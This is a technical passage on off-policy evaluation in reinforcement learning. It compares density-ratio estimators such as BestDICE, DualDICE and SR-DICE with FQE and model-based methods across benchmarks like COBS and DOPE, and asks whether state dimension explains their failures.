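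### No overall winner in COBS

Voloshin and colleagues ran thousands of experiments and found that no estimator or family of estimators was best in all of them. The table shows how often some of the leading methods came within 10% of the lowest error.

| Estimator | Near-top frequency |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | 30.0% |
| FQE | 23.7% |
| Kernel density-ratio method | 19.0% |
| Weighted doubly robust with FQE | 17.8% |
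| MAGIC with Q(λ) | 17.3% |
| Q(λ) | 15.0% |
| Step-wise weighted importance sampling | 4.7% |

MAGIC is Thomas and Brunskill's blend of a weighted doubly robust estimate with a direct one, and Q(λ) is a multi-step version of FQE. FQE had four chances to score well, once alone and three times in a hybrid, while the kernel method had only one because COBS includes no hybrid of it. The kernel method's third place is therefore quite impressive.

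The kernel method was strongest on long episodes of tabular tasks, where the estimator can store a separate number for each state. On Graph, with similar policies and long episodes, it clearly beat all four forms of trajectory importance sampling. On Gridworld, it and FQE were the most accurate direct methods when data were scarce, but Q(λ) did better as the data grew. In the earlier version of their study, Voloshin and colleagues recommend the kernel method for long episodes, mild policy mismatch and a good kernel, although they also report that it performed well under large mismatches in tabular tasks.

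In the pixel version of Mountain Car, with 250-step episodes and a fairly large policy mismatch, FQE and the kernel method tended to beat the other direct methods that Voloshin and colleagues were able to run. But the kernel method could also do worse than other methods in pixel-based tasks, and they note that a good kernel is hard to choose for such tasks.

Suppose a car covers 10 white pixels on a black background. Two images that show the car in non-overlapping places differ in exactly 20 pixels, whether the places are one car's width apart or at opposite ends of the track. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels would give both pairs the same similarity score. The method needs to pool arrivals in nearby states, but this kernel does not distinguish them from distant ones.

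Larger batches also slow the kernel method because its loss compares pairs of transitions. A batch of 1,000 requires about a million comparisons. Voloshin and colleagues advise using the largest batch possible, but warn that this can slow training significantly.

The result on pixel Mountain Car is still evidence that having thousands of inputs does not by itself make density ratios unlearnable. The evidence is limited because it shows only that the kernel method did well relative to its rivals. All the methods may have been less accurate with pixels than with position and velocity.

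On Enduro, no direct method convincingly beat a plain average of the logged returns, which ignores the target policy. A density-ratio method would give about the same estimate if it set every ratio to 1. Voloshin and colleagues suggest that current estimators may need far more data on Atari games, and note that iterative methods such as FQE typically do not converge on tasks this complex. Because the other direct methods also struggled, the kernel method's failure on Enduro is weak evidence about density ratios in particular. Enduro's episodes also last 1,000 steps, so the images may not be the main problem.

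### Long episodes against policy mismatch

Voloshin and colleagues found that a larger gap between the policies hurt importance sampling more than longer episodes did, although researchers often assume that episode length is the main threat. They started with short episodes and similar policies. Lengthening the episodes made accuracy about 10 times worse, while a comparable increase in the gap between the policies made it about 100 times worse.

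"Comparable" here means similar on their mismatch measure, the upper limit on trajectory weights. For example, the limit is about 12,000 both when the largest action ratio is 1.8 over 16 steps and when it is 10.5 over 4 steps, but the experiment suggests that the second kind of problem is much harder in practice.

Density-ratio methods solve the problem of long episodes, but they can still fail badly when the behaviour and target policies are very different. In the earlier two-state example, the largest density ratio was 3.24 regardless of episode length. If the behaviour policy chose R only 8.6% of the time instead of half the time, the action ratio would be 10.5 and the largest density ratio would be about 110.

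### Rankings in RL Unplugged

Fu and colleagues ran eight estimators on the RL Unplugged half of DOPE. Two of them, BestDICE and the variational power method, were density-ratio methods. Two were versions of FQE, one trained with an ordinary squared loss (FQE-L2) and one that learns a distribution of returns. Another two used learned models to predict the next state. The feed-forward model predicts all the state variables at once, while the autoregressive model predicts them one at a time and uses each prediction to help with the next.

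| Estimator | Median absolute error | Median rank correlation | Median regret@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 9.71 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Distributional FQE | 12.66 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Doubly robust | 24.63 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| FQE-L2 | 27.91 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Feed-forward model | 30.12 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| BestDICE | 31.42 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Importance sampling | 44.29 | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Variational power method | 46.22 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

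These figures are medians over nine tasks, with regret rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the candidates' true values were spread evenly over that range, picking five at random would give an average regret@5 of about 0.17. Only the autoregressive model and distributional FQE did better.

BestDICE's median error was only slightly higher than those of the feed-forward model and FQE-L2, but only the other two ranked the candidate policies usefully. On the running cheetah, BestDICE had less than half the error of FQE-L2 (23 against 48), yet its rank correlation was 0.07, compared with 0.56 for FQE-L2. An estimator can combine low error with poor ranking by giving every candidate a similar, middling value. This explains at most part of BestDICE's results, because its average error was 103 on the manipulator's ball task, where the true values mostly lie between 10 and 50.

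The biggest surprise was how well the learned models did, because in COBS the learned-model method was among the worst direct methods and did especially badly in complex tasks. One likely reason is that a model has far more to predict when the state is an image than when it is a list of at most 67 numbers. The choice of network also mattered, since the autoregressive model's median error was a third of the feed-forward model's. Even the autoregressive model failed on the ball task, with a correlation of −0.33. Fu and colleagues found that when this model did badly, it gave all the policies similar values. Distributional FQE failed more dangerously, by greatly overestimating poor policies.

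### Is state dimension the cause?

If high-dimensional states caused the failures, BestDICE should do reasonably well on Cartpole and get worse as the number of state variables rises. The table gives the rank correlation for every task in RL Unplugged.

| Task | State variables | BestDICE | Variational power method | Importance sampling | FQE-L2 | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
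| Cartpole swing-up | 5 | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Finger turn | 12 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.45 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Cheetah run | 17 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Fish swim | 24 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.17 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Walker stand | 24 | −0.11 | −0.35 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Walker walk | 24 | −0.58 | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Manipulator, ball | 44 | 0.19 | 0.61 | −0.72 | 0.70 | −0.33 |
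| Manipulator, peg | 44 | −0.35 | 0.41 | −0.25 | −0.48 | 0.47 |
| Humanoid run | 67 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 0.90 |

BestDICE shows no clear trend with dimension. Its best and worst results both come from tasks with 24 state variables, and it did about as badly on Cartpole as on the humanoid. Across the nine tasks, the rank correlation between the number of state variables and BestDICE's score is 0.17, whereas the dimension explanation predicts a negative correlation. The correlation is 0.53 for the variational power method and −0.46 for FQE-L2, so only FQE-L2 appears to get worse with dimension. With only nine tasks, random rankings would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.35, so none of these figures is strong evidence of a trend.

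Cartpole provides the clearest evidence that these methods can fail even when the state has few dimensions. DualDICE estimated values accurately on a version with 4 state variables, and BestDICE also worked on Cartpole in tests by Yang and colleagues. On DOPE's version, which has 5 state variables, BestDICE could not rank the policies. The variational power method had a correlation of only 0.01 there, even though Fu and colleagues used the true values on this task to tune it. These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because DOPE's swing-up task is harder than balancing a pole and the earlier tests measured error rather than ranking.

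The humanoid task was too hard for several methods. FQE-L2 and the doubly robust estimator had correlations of about zero, a regret@5 of 0.99 and larger errors than BestDICE (56 and 54, against 31). Distributional FQE had a correlation of 0.74 on the same data. Two implementations of FQE therefore differed as much on this task as FQE and BestDICE typically do.

Importance sampling had the highest correlation on the humanoid, 0.91, but no useful correlation on Cartpole. The humanoid result is strange because 21 action variables should make the weights very uneven. The unevenness may have helped with ranking. If a few logged episodes carry nearly all the weight, each estimate mostly reflects the rewards in the episodes whose actions best match the candidate's. The log contains both successes and failures, so a good candidate may match the successful episodes. Nobody has tested this explanation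 on DOPE. The humanoid estimates were still inaccurate, with an average error of 28 on a task where the candidates' values range from near 0 to about 80.

Some of BestDICE's correlations are also too strong to be due to chance. With around 90 independent candidates, random rankings would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so −0.58 on the walking task suggests that BestDICE systematically ranked worse policies higher. Many of the candidates are snapshots of the same training runs, so the effective number is smaller, but probably not small enough for chance to explain a correlation this low.

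DOPE therefore shows that these two density-ratio methods often fail on tasks of this kind, but it doesn't establish that dimension is the reason. Dimension could still have an effect that is masked by the much larger logs of some of the harder tasks.

### Results on the D4RL logs

The D4RL half is harder because its logs may not cover what the candidate policies do. Fu and colleagues report results for five estimators on it, but not for the learned models, which did so well on RL Unplugged.

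| Estimator | Median absolute error | Median rank correlation | Median regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQE-L2 | 398 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust | 412 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| BestDICE | 530 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| Variational power method | 586 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Importance sampling | 604 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The median correlations for FQE, doubly robust estimation and importance sampling are too close to rank the three methods, because they cover only 25 logs and each correlation is very noisy, with only 11 candidates in most tasks. BestDICE's correlation was negative on 19 of the 25 logs, which would be very unlikely by chance if the logs were independent. They aren't fully independent, because the same candidates appear in every log for a given robot, but BestDICE again seems to have been misleading rather than just uninformative.

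In its main text, the study ranks FQE best on regret@1 based on averages, but importance sampling has the lower median, 0.18 against 0.24. Averaging the published regrets over all 39 logs gives 0.29 for FQE and 0.30 for importance sampling, a difference too small to matter. Importance sampling had lower regret on a typical log but very high regret on several, so the choice between them depends on how much a user minds an occasional bad pick.

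BestDICE had the lowest average error on 8 of the 39 logs, including two of the three Hopper logs, though sometimes by a trivial margin. It did worst relative to the other estimators on AntMaze, where its error reached 19.6 on one log and was above 14 on two others. No other estimator had an error above 1.6 on any AntMaze log.

Density-ratio methods can easily produce errors like this because they estimate the average reward per step, which must be multiplied by 200 to get a value at a discount factor of 0.995. An error of 19.6 in the value is therefore an error of only about 0.1 in the average reward. AntMaze gives a reward only when the robot reaches its goal, so the true average is tiny, and putting slightly too much weight on a few successful steps is enough to ruin the estimate.

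The variational power method uses the same conversion, yet it had the lowest error on five of the six AntMaze logs. This does not show that it learned good ratios, because if most candidate policies rarely reach the goal, an estimate near zero for every policy would also have a low error. Such estimates would not help to choose between the policies. On one of the logs for the large maze, the method's error was 0.02 and its regret was 0.88. Fu and colleagues conclude that no estimator had good absolute errors on AntMaze, and that only importance sampling had correlations consistently above zero.

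D4RL also allows a rough check on the effect of state dimension, because all four running robots have expert, medium and random logs. The comparison below averages each robot's errors over those three logs.

| Robot | State variables | BestDICE error | FQE-L2 error | BestDICE error relative to FQE-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 199 | 275 | 0.72 |
| Walker2D | 17 | 376 | 386 | 0.98 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 1,257 | 1,060 | 1.19 |
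| Ant | 111 | 528 | 442 | 1.19 |

BestDICE has its largest advantage on the robot with the fewest variables, which is the closest thing in DOPE to a pattern that fits the dimension explanation. But its advantage is the same on HalfCheetah, with 17 variables, as on Ant, with 111, and it differs between the two robots with 17 variables. Ant's extra contact-force readings may add little to the difficulty. The rank correlations do not support the pattern either. BestDICE's ranged from −0.36 to −0.13 on Ant and from −0.70 to −0.08 on HalfCheetah.

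Changing only the log could affect a method's results as much as changing the robot. On Walker2D, BestDICE's correlation was −0.37 with the expert log and 0.55 with the log of a partly trained agent's past experience. Some of that difference must be noise, because there were only 11 candidates. FQE-L2's correlation also varied, from 0.78 with HalfCheetah's expert log to −0.11 with its random log. Fu and colleagues conclude that no method they tested was reliably robust to such changes.

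### How the benchmark's designers explain the failures

Fu and colleagues were somewhat surprised by the results for density-ratio methods, which had looked promising in other tests. Neither of the two explanations they propose concerns state dimension.

They first point to the relationship between the data and the candidate policies. In their experience, every method works better when the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the target policy. Earlier tests of density-ratio methods, such as DualDICE's on Reacher, often used such a behaviour policy, but RL Unplugged does not.

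This could explain why BestDICE did worse than in earlier papers, but it doesn't fully explain why FQE held up better, because the noisy setup is supposed to help every method. The *AVG-DICE* experiments also suggest that the explanation is incomplete, because most existing density-ratio methods did badly there even though the behaviour policy was a noisier version of the target policy. However, Che and colleagues did not retune BestDICE for those experiments.

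The second explanation is that FQE and learned models have benefited from years of deep reinforcement learning research. Researchers have refined networks and training methods for value functions and dynamics models on very similar robot tasks, but have done much less of this for density ratios. The large differences between the two versions of FQE and between the two learned models make this explanation plausible. If changing the loss or the architecture can halve a method's median error, a better implementation might also improve BestDICE a lot. DOPE cannot show how much, because it includes only one version of BestDICE.

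A third possible cause is the lack of exact density ratios for the deterministic D4PG candidates in RL Unplugged. This problem affects every task in that half of the benchmark, including Cartpole, so it could cause failures regardless of the number of state variables. Testing this would require separate results for the deterministic and random candidates, which the published tables do not include.

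### STITCH-OPE and a kernel method that improved with dimension

Later papers sometimes cite DOPE as evidence that density-ratio methods fail in high dimensions. *STITCH-OPE* is more careful, saying that the failures occur on high-dimensional tasks where the target policy is not similar to the behaviour policy. Its experiments include a density-ratio method, and the results do not suggest that dimension is the main problem.

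STITCH-OPE simulates policies with a learned diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. To limit the build-up of errors from step-by-step prediction, it cuts the log into short segments, typically of 8 steps, and learns to generate a whole segment from its first state. To evaluate a policy, it generates one segment after another, starting each from the last state of the previous one, until the episode is complete. A second network predicts the rewards.

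Left alone, the diffusion model would imitate the behaviour policy. STITCH-OPE therefore nudges each segment $\tau$ during noise removal, in the direction

$$g(\tau)=\alpha\,\nabla_\tau\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\lambda\,\nabla_\tau\sum_{t}\log\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The first term favours actions that the target policy would take. The second discourages actions that are common only because the behaviour policy took them often. If $\alpha=\lambda=1$, the sum that guides the simulation is the gradient of the logarithm of the trajectory weight used in importance sampling. In practice, that setting can push segments into physically impossible states, while $\lambda=0$ keeps them too close to the logged data. The best results came from a positive $\lambda$ smaller than $\alpha$.

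STITCH-OPE's error bound grows exponentially with the length of a segment but only quadratically with the number of segments. If the action ratio can be as large as 1.8, the exponential factor is about 110 for an 8-step segment and around $10^{196}$ for a full episode of 768 steps. The bound holds only if the target policy's actions have some probability under the behaviour policy and the model generates behaviour segments accurately. When coverage is missing, STITCH-OPE can produce convincing episodes that could never happen.

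The density-ratio baseline is a kernel method that learns a ratio for each state-action pair. The table compares its rank correlations with those of some other estimators.

| Task | State variables | Kernel density-ratio method | Importance sampling | FQE | STITCH-OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | −0.40 | −0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
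| Walker2D | 17 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.87 |

The kernel method did worst on Pendulum, which has 3 state variables, and best on HalfCheetah, which has 17. Its regret@1 on Pendulum was 0.85, so it usually chose one of the worst policies. On HalfCheetah, its regret was below 0.01 and its error was lower than STITCH-OPE's, although another diffusion method had an even lower error. The table shows that a density-ratio method can fail with 3 state variables and succeed with 17, but it does not show that extra variables help, because the target policies for Pendulum and Acrobot come from a different training procedure from those for the robots.

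When *STITCH-OPE* replaced the target policies with diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise, the kernel method again did well on HalfCheetah. Its correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for STITCH-OPE, and its error was the lowest of the five estimators. On Hopper and Walker2D its correlations were 0.35 and 0.45, but its regrets, 0.41 and 0.59, were the highest of the five.

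These results somewhat overstate the kernel method's accuracy, because they use whichever of five kernel widths had the lowest error, and finding that width required the true values. The comparison also leaves out DICE. The appendix reports that variants of DICE performed unsatisfactorily but gives no figures, so readers cannot tell whether they failed on the small tasks, the large ones or both.

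A separate test on Hopper varied the episode length from 128 to 1,000 steps. STITCH-OPE had the lowest error at every length, and all six methods got worse as episodes grew. The test did not include the density-ratio method, whose theoretical advantage should be greatest in long episodes.

### Prior-data fitted networks

A different approach is to learn from many artificial evaluation problems before seeing the real one. Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, generate thousands of decision problems small enough to calculate the target policy's value exactly, each with a behaviour policy, a target policy and a log. They train a network, InCOPE, to predict that value from a summary of the log and the target policy. The trained network can then produce an estimate from a new log immediately, without further training.

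The summary lists the frequency and average reward of each state-action pair, and the estimated transition probabilities. The network repeatedly passes information between states along those transitions, weighted by the target policy's actions. This resembles how FQE passes value back from later states, except that the network has learned from other problems how to fill gaps in the data.

Yu and colleagues tested InCOPE on four tabular problems: navigating a grid, treating a tumour, dispatching vehicles and treating sepsis. They trained a separate network for each domain. The logs were small, with 4 to 160 episodes. The table gives the average absolute error.

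| Estimator | Grid | Tumour | Dispatch | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 1.519 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| FQE | 0.982 | 2.329 | 13.248 | 0.467 |
| Tabular marginalized importance sampling | 0.982 | 2.293 | 13.069 | 0.461 |
| Learned model | 0.953 | 1.686 | 1.368 | 0.211 |
| InCOPE | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |

In each domain, InCOPE's error was 20% to 67% lower than the best conventional estimator's. A single network trained on all four domains also beat every conventional estimator. The advantage shrank with more data in the dispatch problem, where the learned model's error was almost as low at 24 episodes.

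The method in this comparison most similar to density-ratio estimation is tabular marginalized importance sampling, which uses counts to estimate the target policy's occupancy of each state. Its errors were almost identical to FQE's in all four domains. With a separate entry for every state, both methods use essentially the same estimated transitions and rewards, so calculating the policy's value from occupancies gives the same answer as calculating it from a value function. Both did very badly on dispatch, presumably because the small logs had no data for many state-action pairs.

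The near tie suggests that the large gap between BestDICE and FQE in DOPE comes from how neural networks learn the two quantities, rather than from any basic disadvantage of using occupancies. But Yu and colleagues did not run a DICE method or any task with continuous states, so their results cannot show whether that learning gets harder as dimension rises. When states almost never recur, InCOPE would also need a new way to summarise the log, because a table of state-action pairs would be impossible.

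InCOPE's accuracy also depends on its training problems. When Yu and colleagues retrained the network without any information from the logs, its error on the grid task rose by only 3%, from 0.785 to 0.812. On sepsis it rose from 0.072 to 0.093, still less than half the error of the best conventional estimator in the main comparison. Much of the network's success in those two domains therefore came from what it had learned in training about typical problems of that kind. The logs mattered far more for dispatch, where removing them tripled the error.

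Replacing the rewards in the training problems with random numbers raised the grid error from 0.764 to 1.679, higher than that of any conventional estimator in the main table. A hospital could sensibly use such a network only if its patients resembled the artificial patients used in training, and a small log may not contain enough information to check whether they do.

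## Experiments on why density-ratio methods fail

The tasks in DOPE differ in so many ways that its results cannot separate the effect of a high-dimensional state from that of poor coverage or a bad training method. Smaller experiments come closer to separating these effects by changing one thing and keeping most of the rest fixed. One team got better results by replacing the training method while keeping the high-dimensional states, and another did so by removing most of the state variables while keeping the training method.

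### SR-DICE: learning ratios without a saddle point

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021) noted that deep reinforcement learning already worked on Atari games played from images and on a simulated humanoid with 376 state variables (a different version from DOPE's, which has 67). Density-ratio methods, however, were mostly tested on tasks such as Mountain Car, with 2 variables, or Cartpole, with 4. They designed SR-DICE to turn the hard part of learning a density ratio into the kind of regression that deep reinforcement learning already does well.

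"SR" stands for successor representation, the expected discounted number of future visits to each state. In the earlier two-state example, the target policy starts in L and makes 1.9 discounted visits to L and 8.1 to R. Multiplying these by $1-\gamma=0.1$ gives the policy's occupancies, 0.19 and 0.81. Dividing the occupancies by the state frequencies in the data, 0.55 and 0.45, gives the state ratios, 0.345 and 1.8.

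Continuous states almost never recur, so SR-DICE adds up features of the states instead of counting visits. It has three steps:

1. Train a network to compress each state-action pair into 256 features, $\phi(s,a)$, from which other networks can recover the action, the reward and the next state.
2. Train a second network, $\psi(s,a)$, to predict the discounted sum of those features under the target policy. This works like FQE, with the features in place of the reward: the regression target is $\phi(s,a)+\gamma\psi(s',a')$.
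3. Write the density ratio as a linear function of the features, $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, and find the coefficients by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\theta^\top\phi(s,a))^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\theta^\top\psi(s_0,a_0)\big]$$

This is the same objective as DualDICE's. DualDICE treats the ratio as a made-up reward and must learn that reward and its value function at the same time. In SR-DICE, the value function of any reward $\theta^\top\phi$ is $\theta^\top\psi$, and $\psi$ is already known by step 3. This leaves a convex quadratic problem with the solution $\theta^*=(1-\gamma)M^{-1}\bar\psi_0$, where $M=\mathbb{E}_D[\phi\phi^\top]$ and $\bar\psi_0$ is the average of $\psi$ at the start of an episode.

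If $\psi$ is exact and the data cover the target policy, this solution is the least-squares fit to the true density ratio. A least-squares fit never has a larger second moment than its target, so the solution cannot be more uneven than the true ratio. But it is not guaranteed to be non-negative or to average 1, the two constraints that BestDICE relies on.

Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that SR-DICE gives exactly the same estimate as using the successor representation directly, without any density ratio. Substituting $\theta^*$ into the reweighted average reward gives

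$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[\theta^{*\top}\phi\,r\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\bar\psi_0^\top M^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_D[\phi\,r]$$

The term $M^{-1}\mathbb{E}_D[\phi\,r]$ contains the coefficients from an ordinary regression of the reward on the features. The direct method fits those coefficients and multiplies them by $\bar\psi_0$, so it gives the same estimate as reweighting, even if $\psi$ is wrong. If the network in the two-state example had learned 7.6 visits to R instead of 8.1, the ratio would be 0.76/0.45 = 1.69 and the reweighted estimate would be 0.45 × 1.69 = 0.76. The direct estimate would be 0.1 × 7.6 = 0.76.

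As Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge, there is no reason to choose SR-DICE over a value-based method if we only want the policy's value. The theorem is more useful for diagnosing why density-ratio methods fail. If SR-DICE succeeds where DualDICE fails, then reweighting rewards by a learned density ratio can't be the cause of DualDICE's failure.

### From 3 state variables to 376

Fujimoto and colleagues compared SR-DICE with DualDICE, GradientDICE, the direct successor estimate and deep temporal-difference learning (deep TD), a close relative of FQE. The tasks involved controlling simulated robots. The behavior and target policies were both noisy versions of the same trained controller, and the target policy's noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

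| | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Logged transitions | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Behaviour policy's noise | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| Steps with a random action | None | 20% |

SR-DICE was clearly more accurate than DualDICE and GradientDICE on nearly every task. In the hard setting, deep TD was the most accurate method on every robot in the main comparison. The older methods' estimates were unstable, especially DualDICE's.

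SR-DICE also beat the older methods on tasks with small states, such as Pendulum, with 3 variables, and Reacher, with 11. The one exception was Humanoid, which had the largest state, with 376 variables. There, GradientDICE did about as well as SR-DICE in the easy setting. If dimension were the main obstacle, we would expect an older method to be least likely to match SR-DICE on Humanoid.

The exact ratios in the easy setting were probably mild, at least for the actions. With policy noise levels of 0.1 and 0.133, the action ratio has a second moment of 1.11 per action variable, or 1.9 for HalfCheetah's 6 action variables and 5.9 for Humanoid's 17. Even at 5.9, half a million transitions have an effective sample size of about 84,000, although any difference in the states the policies visit would lower that figure.

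In the hard setting, the action ratio has a second moment of roughly 1,400 on Humanoid, compared with only about 15 on HalfCheetah. The effective sample size of 50,000 Humanoid transitions is therefore about 36. An estimator with the exact ratios would also be unreliable, so the hard Humanoid results are a poor test of how well a method learns ratios.

The two settings differ in both the amount of data and the gap between the policies, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters more. Further tests on HalfCheetah varied each separately. SR-DICE still did well with only 5,000 transitions, or five episodes. Raising the behaviour policy's noise to 0.5 left the results broadly similar, though the value-based methods became more biased. Changing the discount factor did not alter the ranking of the methods.

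Tuning does not explain the gap either, because Fujimoto and colleagues searched for good learning rates for DualDICE and GradientDICE but left SR-DICE at the default settings of an existing deep reinforcement learning algorithm. However, they did not include BestDICE, which is usually the best of the older family.

### When both policies are the same

In the simplest and most informative experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues used the same deterministic controller as both the behaviour policy and the target policy on HalfCheetah. There was therefore no policy mismatch to correct, and coverage was as good as it could be. DualDICE and GradientDICE still did surprisingly poorly.

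The correct density ratios in this test are not all exactly 1, because the occupancy discounts later steps and the log does not. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a state that occurs only at the very start of an episode has a ratio of 10, and one that occurs only at the end has a ratio close to zero. But the ratios are not extreme. Their second moment is at most 5, so 50,000 transitions would still have an effective sample size of about 10,000.

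Poor coverage and uneven ratios therefore can't explain this failure, so it must come from how the two methods learn ratios from a finite log. That fits the theory of saddle-point training, in which two networks' updates can cycle around the solution. But the test used only HalfCheetah, which has 17 state variables. Repeating it on a task with 3 or 376 would have shown whether the training gets harder as the state grows.

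A smaller experiment in the appendix suggests that training is difficult even when there are very few states. It uses a deterministic chain of five states with two actions, where the correct ratios are known and all ten state-action pairs are equally common in the data. Each method used a small neural network and a learning rate chosen for that method. SR-DICE learned much faster than the other two, and GradientDICE was still improving after 50,000 steps.

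SR-DICE also ended with the lowest error when the input identified each state separately. When the five states shared three overlapping features, DualDICE eventually reached a lower error than SR-DICE. SR-DICE's advantage depends on having features that can express the ratio, and here it could only build ratios from those three features because it skipped its encoding step.

### Larger networks and borrowed features

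Besides its different training objective, SR-DICE has an extra network and features learned in advance, which DualDICE lacks. Either of these might explain its success, so Fujimoto and colleagues tested both possibilities on HalfCheetah in the hard setting.

Adding a hidden layer to the networks in DualDICE and GradientDICE made them very slightly worse, so a lack of capacity was not the problem. Giving GradientDICE the borrowed encoded features $\phi$ made no difference, and giving it the borrowed successor features $\psi$ made it much worse. DualDICE improved slightly when its networks took $\psi$ as input, and a lot when it used only linear functions of $\psi$.

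The large gain for DualDICE came from changing the features and simplifying the functions at the same time. Linear functions remove most of the complications that neural networks add to the saddle-point problem. GradientDICE did not benefit from the same changes, so good features do not help every method, but they seem to help when they suit the method.

### Atari: thousands of inputs

The Atari tests had by far the largest states, each a stack of four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The log had a million transitions from a behaviour policy that took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise followed the target policy.

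DualDICE and GradientDICE diverged, and their errors often reached many orders of magnitude. SR-DICE, the direct successor estimate and deep TD remained stable and performed about equally. This result is the paper's strongest evidence that the older methods fail on large inputs.

The robot and Atari experiments differed in batch size as well as dimension. On the robot tasks, the density-ratio methods trained on batches of 2,048 transitions, the size DualDICE's designers recommended. On Atari, every method used batches of 32. Small batches make each gradient step noisier, which may be a particular problem for a saddle-point method that already tends to circle the solution. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DualDICE could work with smaller batches on the robot tasks, but did not test this in detail. Without an Atari run using large batches, it is hard to know how much of the divergence the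 images caused.

The stable methods were not accurate either. On most games, the behaviour policy's return was closer to the target policy's value than any estimate was, by a fairly wide margin, partly because the two policies were so similar. When the behaviour policy came from a separately trained agent, the direct successor estimate was more accurate than the behaviour policy's return on one game, Asterix, but the pattern otherwise stayed the same.

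A method can therefore outperform DualDICE and still be useless in practice. The direct methods in COBS had the same problem on Enduro.

### Testing the ratios on 1,000 reward functions

Errors in the ratios can cancel for one reward function, but correct ratios give the right value for every reward function. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore tested the ratios learned in the hard setting on 1,000 reward functions, each produced by a neural network with random weights. They estimated the true values from 100 episodes of the target policy.

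SR-DICE had the lowest error of the density-ratio methods on more than 80% of the reward functions overall, and on more than 98% for Humanoid, so its advantage in the main experiments did not depend on one favorable reward function. The Humanoid result is surprising because the exact ratios there are so uneven. SR-DICE's weights are a linear function of 256 features, which makes them much smoother than the exact ratios. They cannot match those ratios, but this may reduce the error on Humanoid.

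SR-DICE was also the strongest of the existing density-ratio methods in Che and colleagues' later comparison.

### Removing state variables by hand

*Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (Pavse and Hanna, 2023) keeps the saddle-point optimization but changes the state representation. Its motivating task is AntUMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a U-shaped maze. The state has 29 variables, including limb angles and body orientation, but the reward depends only on the robot's position. Two successful policies must follow roughly the same route, even if they move the legs differently at every step. A density ratio over all 29 variables is still sensitive to those differences.

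Their TwoPath example shows this in a simple case. From the starting state, a policy can go to state 1 or state 2, which have the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. The behaviour policy almost always goes to state 1 and the target policy almost always goes to state 2. For one of the actions, the density ratio is close to 0 in state 1 and about 100 in state 2, but it is 1 if we merge the two states.

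Ratios like these arise when the behavior policy visits state 1 with probability 99% and state 2 with probability 1%, and the target policy does the reverse. The ratio is 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.01 in state 1 and 0.99/0.01 = 99 in state 2. The second moment of the ratio is about 98, so a log with 1,000 visits to the two states is worth about 10 equally weighted visits. After the states are merged, all 1,000 visits count. Merging loses no information about the reward, because the reward doesn't depend on which path the policy took.

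Pavse and Hanna prove that merging can never increase the variance of the exact ratios:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(w^{\text{merged}}\big)\le \mathrm{Var}(w)$$

The proof adds one state at a time to a group, but a shorter argument also works. The merged ratio is the average of the original ratios in the group, weighted by how common each state is in the data. In TwoPath, this is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 99 ≈ 1. Averaging within groups can reduce the variance of the ratios but not increase it, and the variance stays the same only if the states merged in each group had equal ratios.

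The same holds for the variance of the value estimate if the logged transitions are independent. In a real log, where consecutive steps are related, the result needs a further condition on the covariances between steps.

Learning the merged ratios is harder than defining them. Pavse and Hanna give three conditions that any two merged states should meet:

1. They have the same rewards for every action.
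2. For every action, they have the same probability of leading to each group of states.
3. The target policy chooses its actions with the same probabilities in both.

The first condition alone makes the estimate unbiased if we know the merged ratios exactly. The other two matter when we have to learn the ratios from a log. Suppose a group contains one state that always leads to the goal and one that never does. If 90% of the logged visits are to the second state, the merged data would give a 10% chance of reaching the goal. If the target policy makes 90% of its visits to the first state, the correct figure is 90%, so the balance equation would use the wrong transition probabilities.

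### What the smaller states achieved

Pavse and Hanna ran BestDICE on the reduced states and called this method AbstractBestDICE. In TwoPath, where all three conditions hold, it recovered the merged ratios accurately. They then tested it on four robot tasks, choosing by hand which state variables to keep.

| Task | Original state variables | Reduced state variables | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
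| Reacher | 11 | 4 | Vector from arm to goal, angular velocities |
| Walker2D | 18 | 3 | Horizontal and vertical position, angle of the body |
| Pusher | 23 | 6 | Vectors from object to arm and from object to goal |
| AntUMaze | 29 | 2 | Position in the maze |

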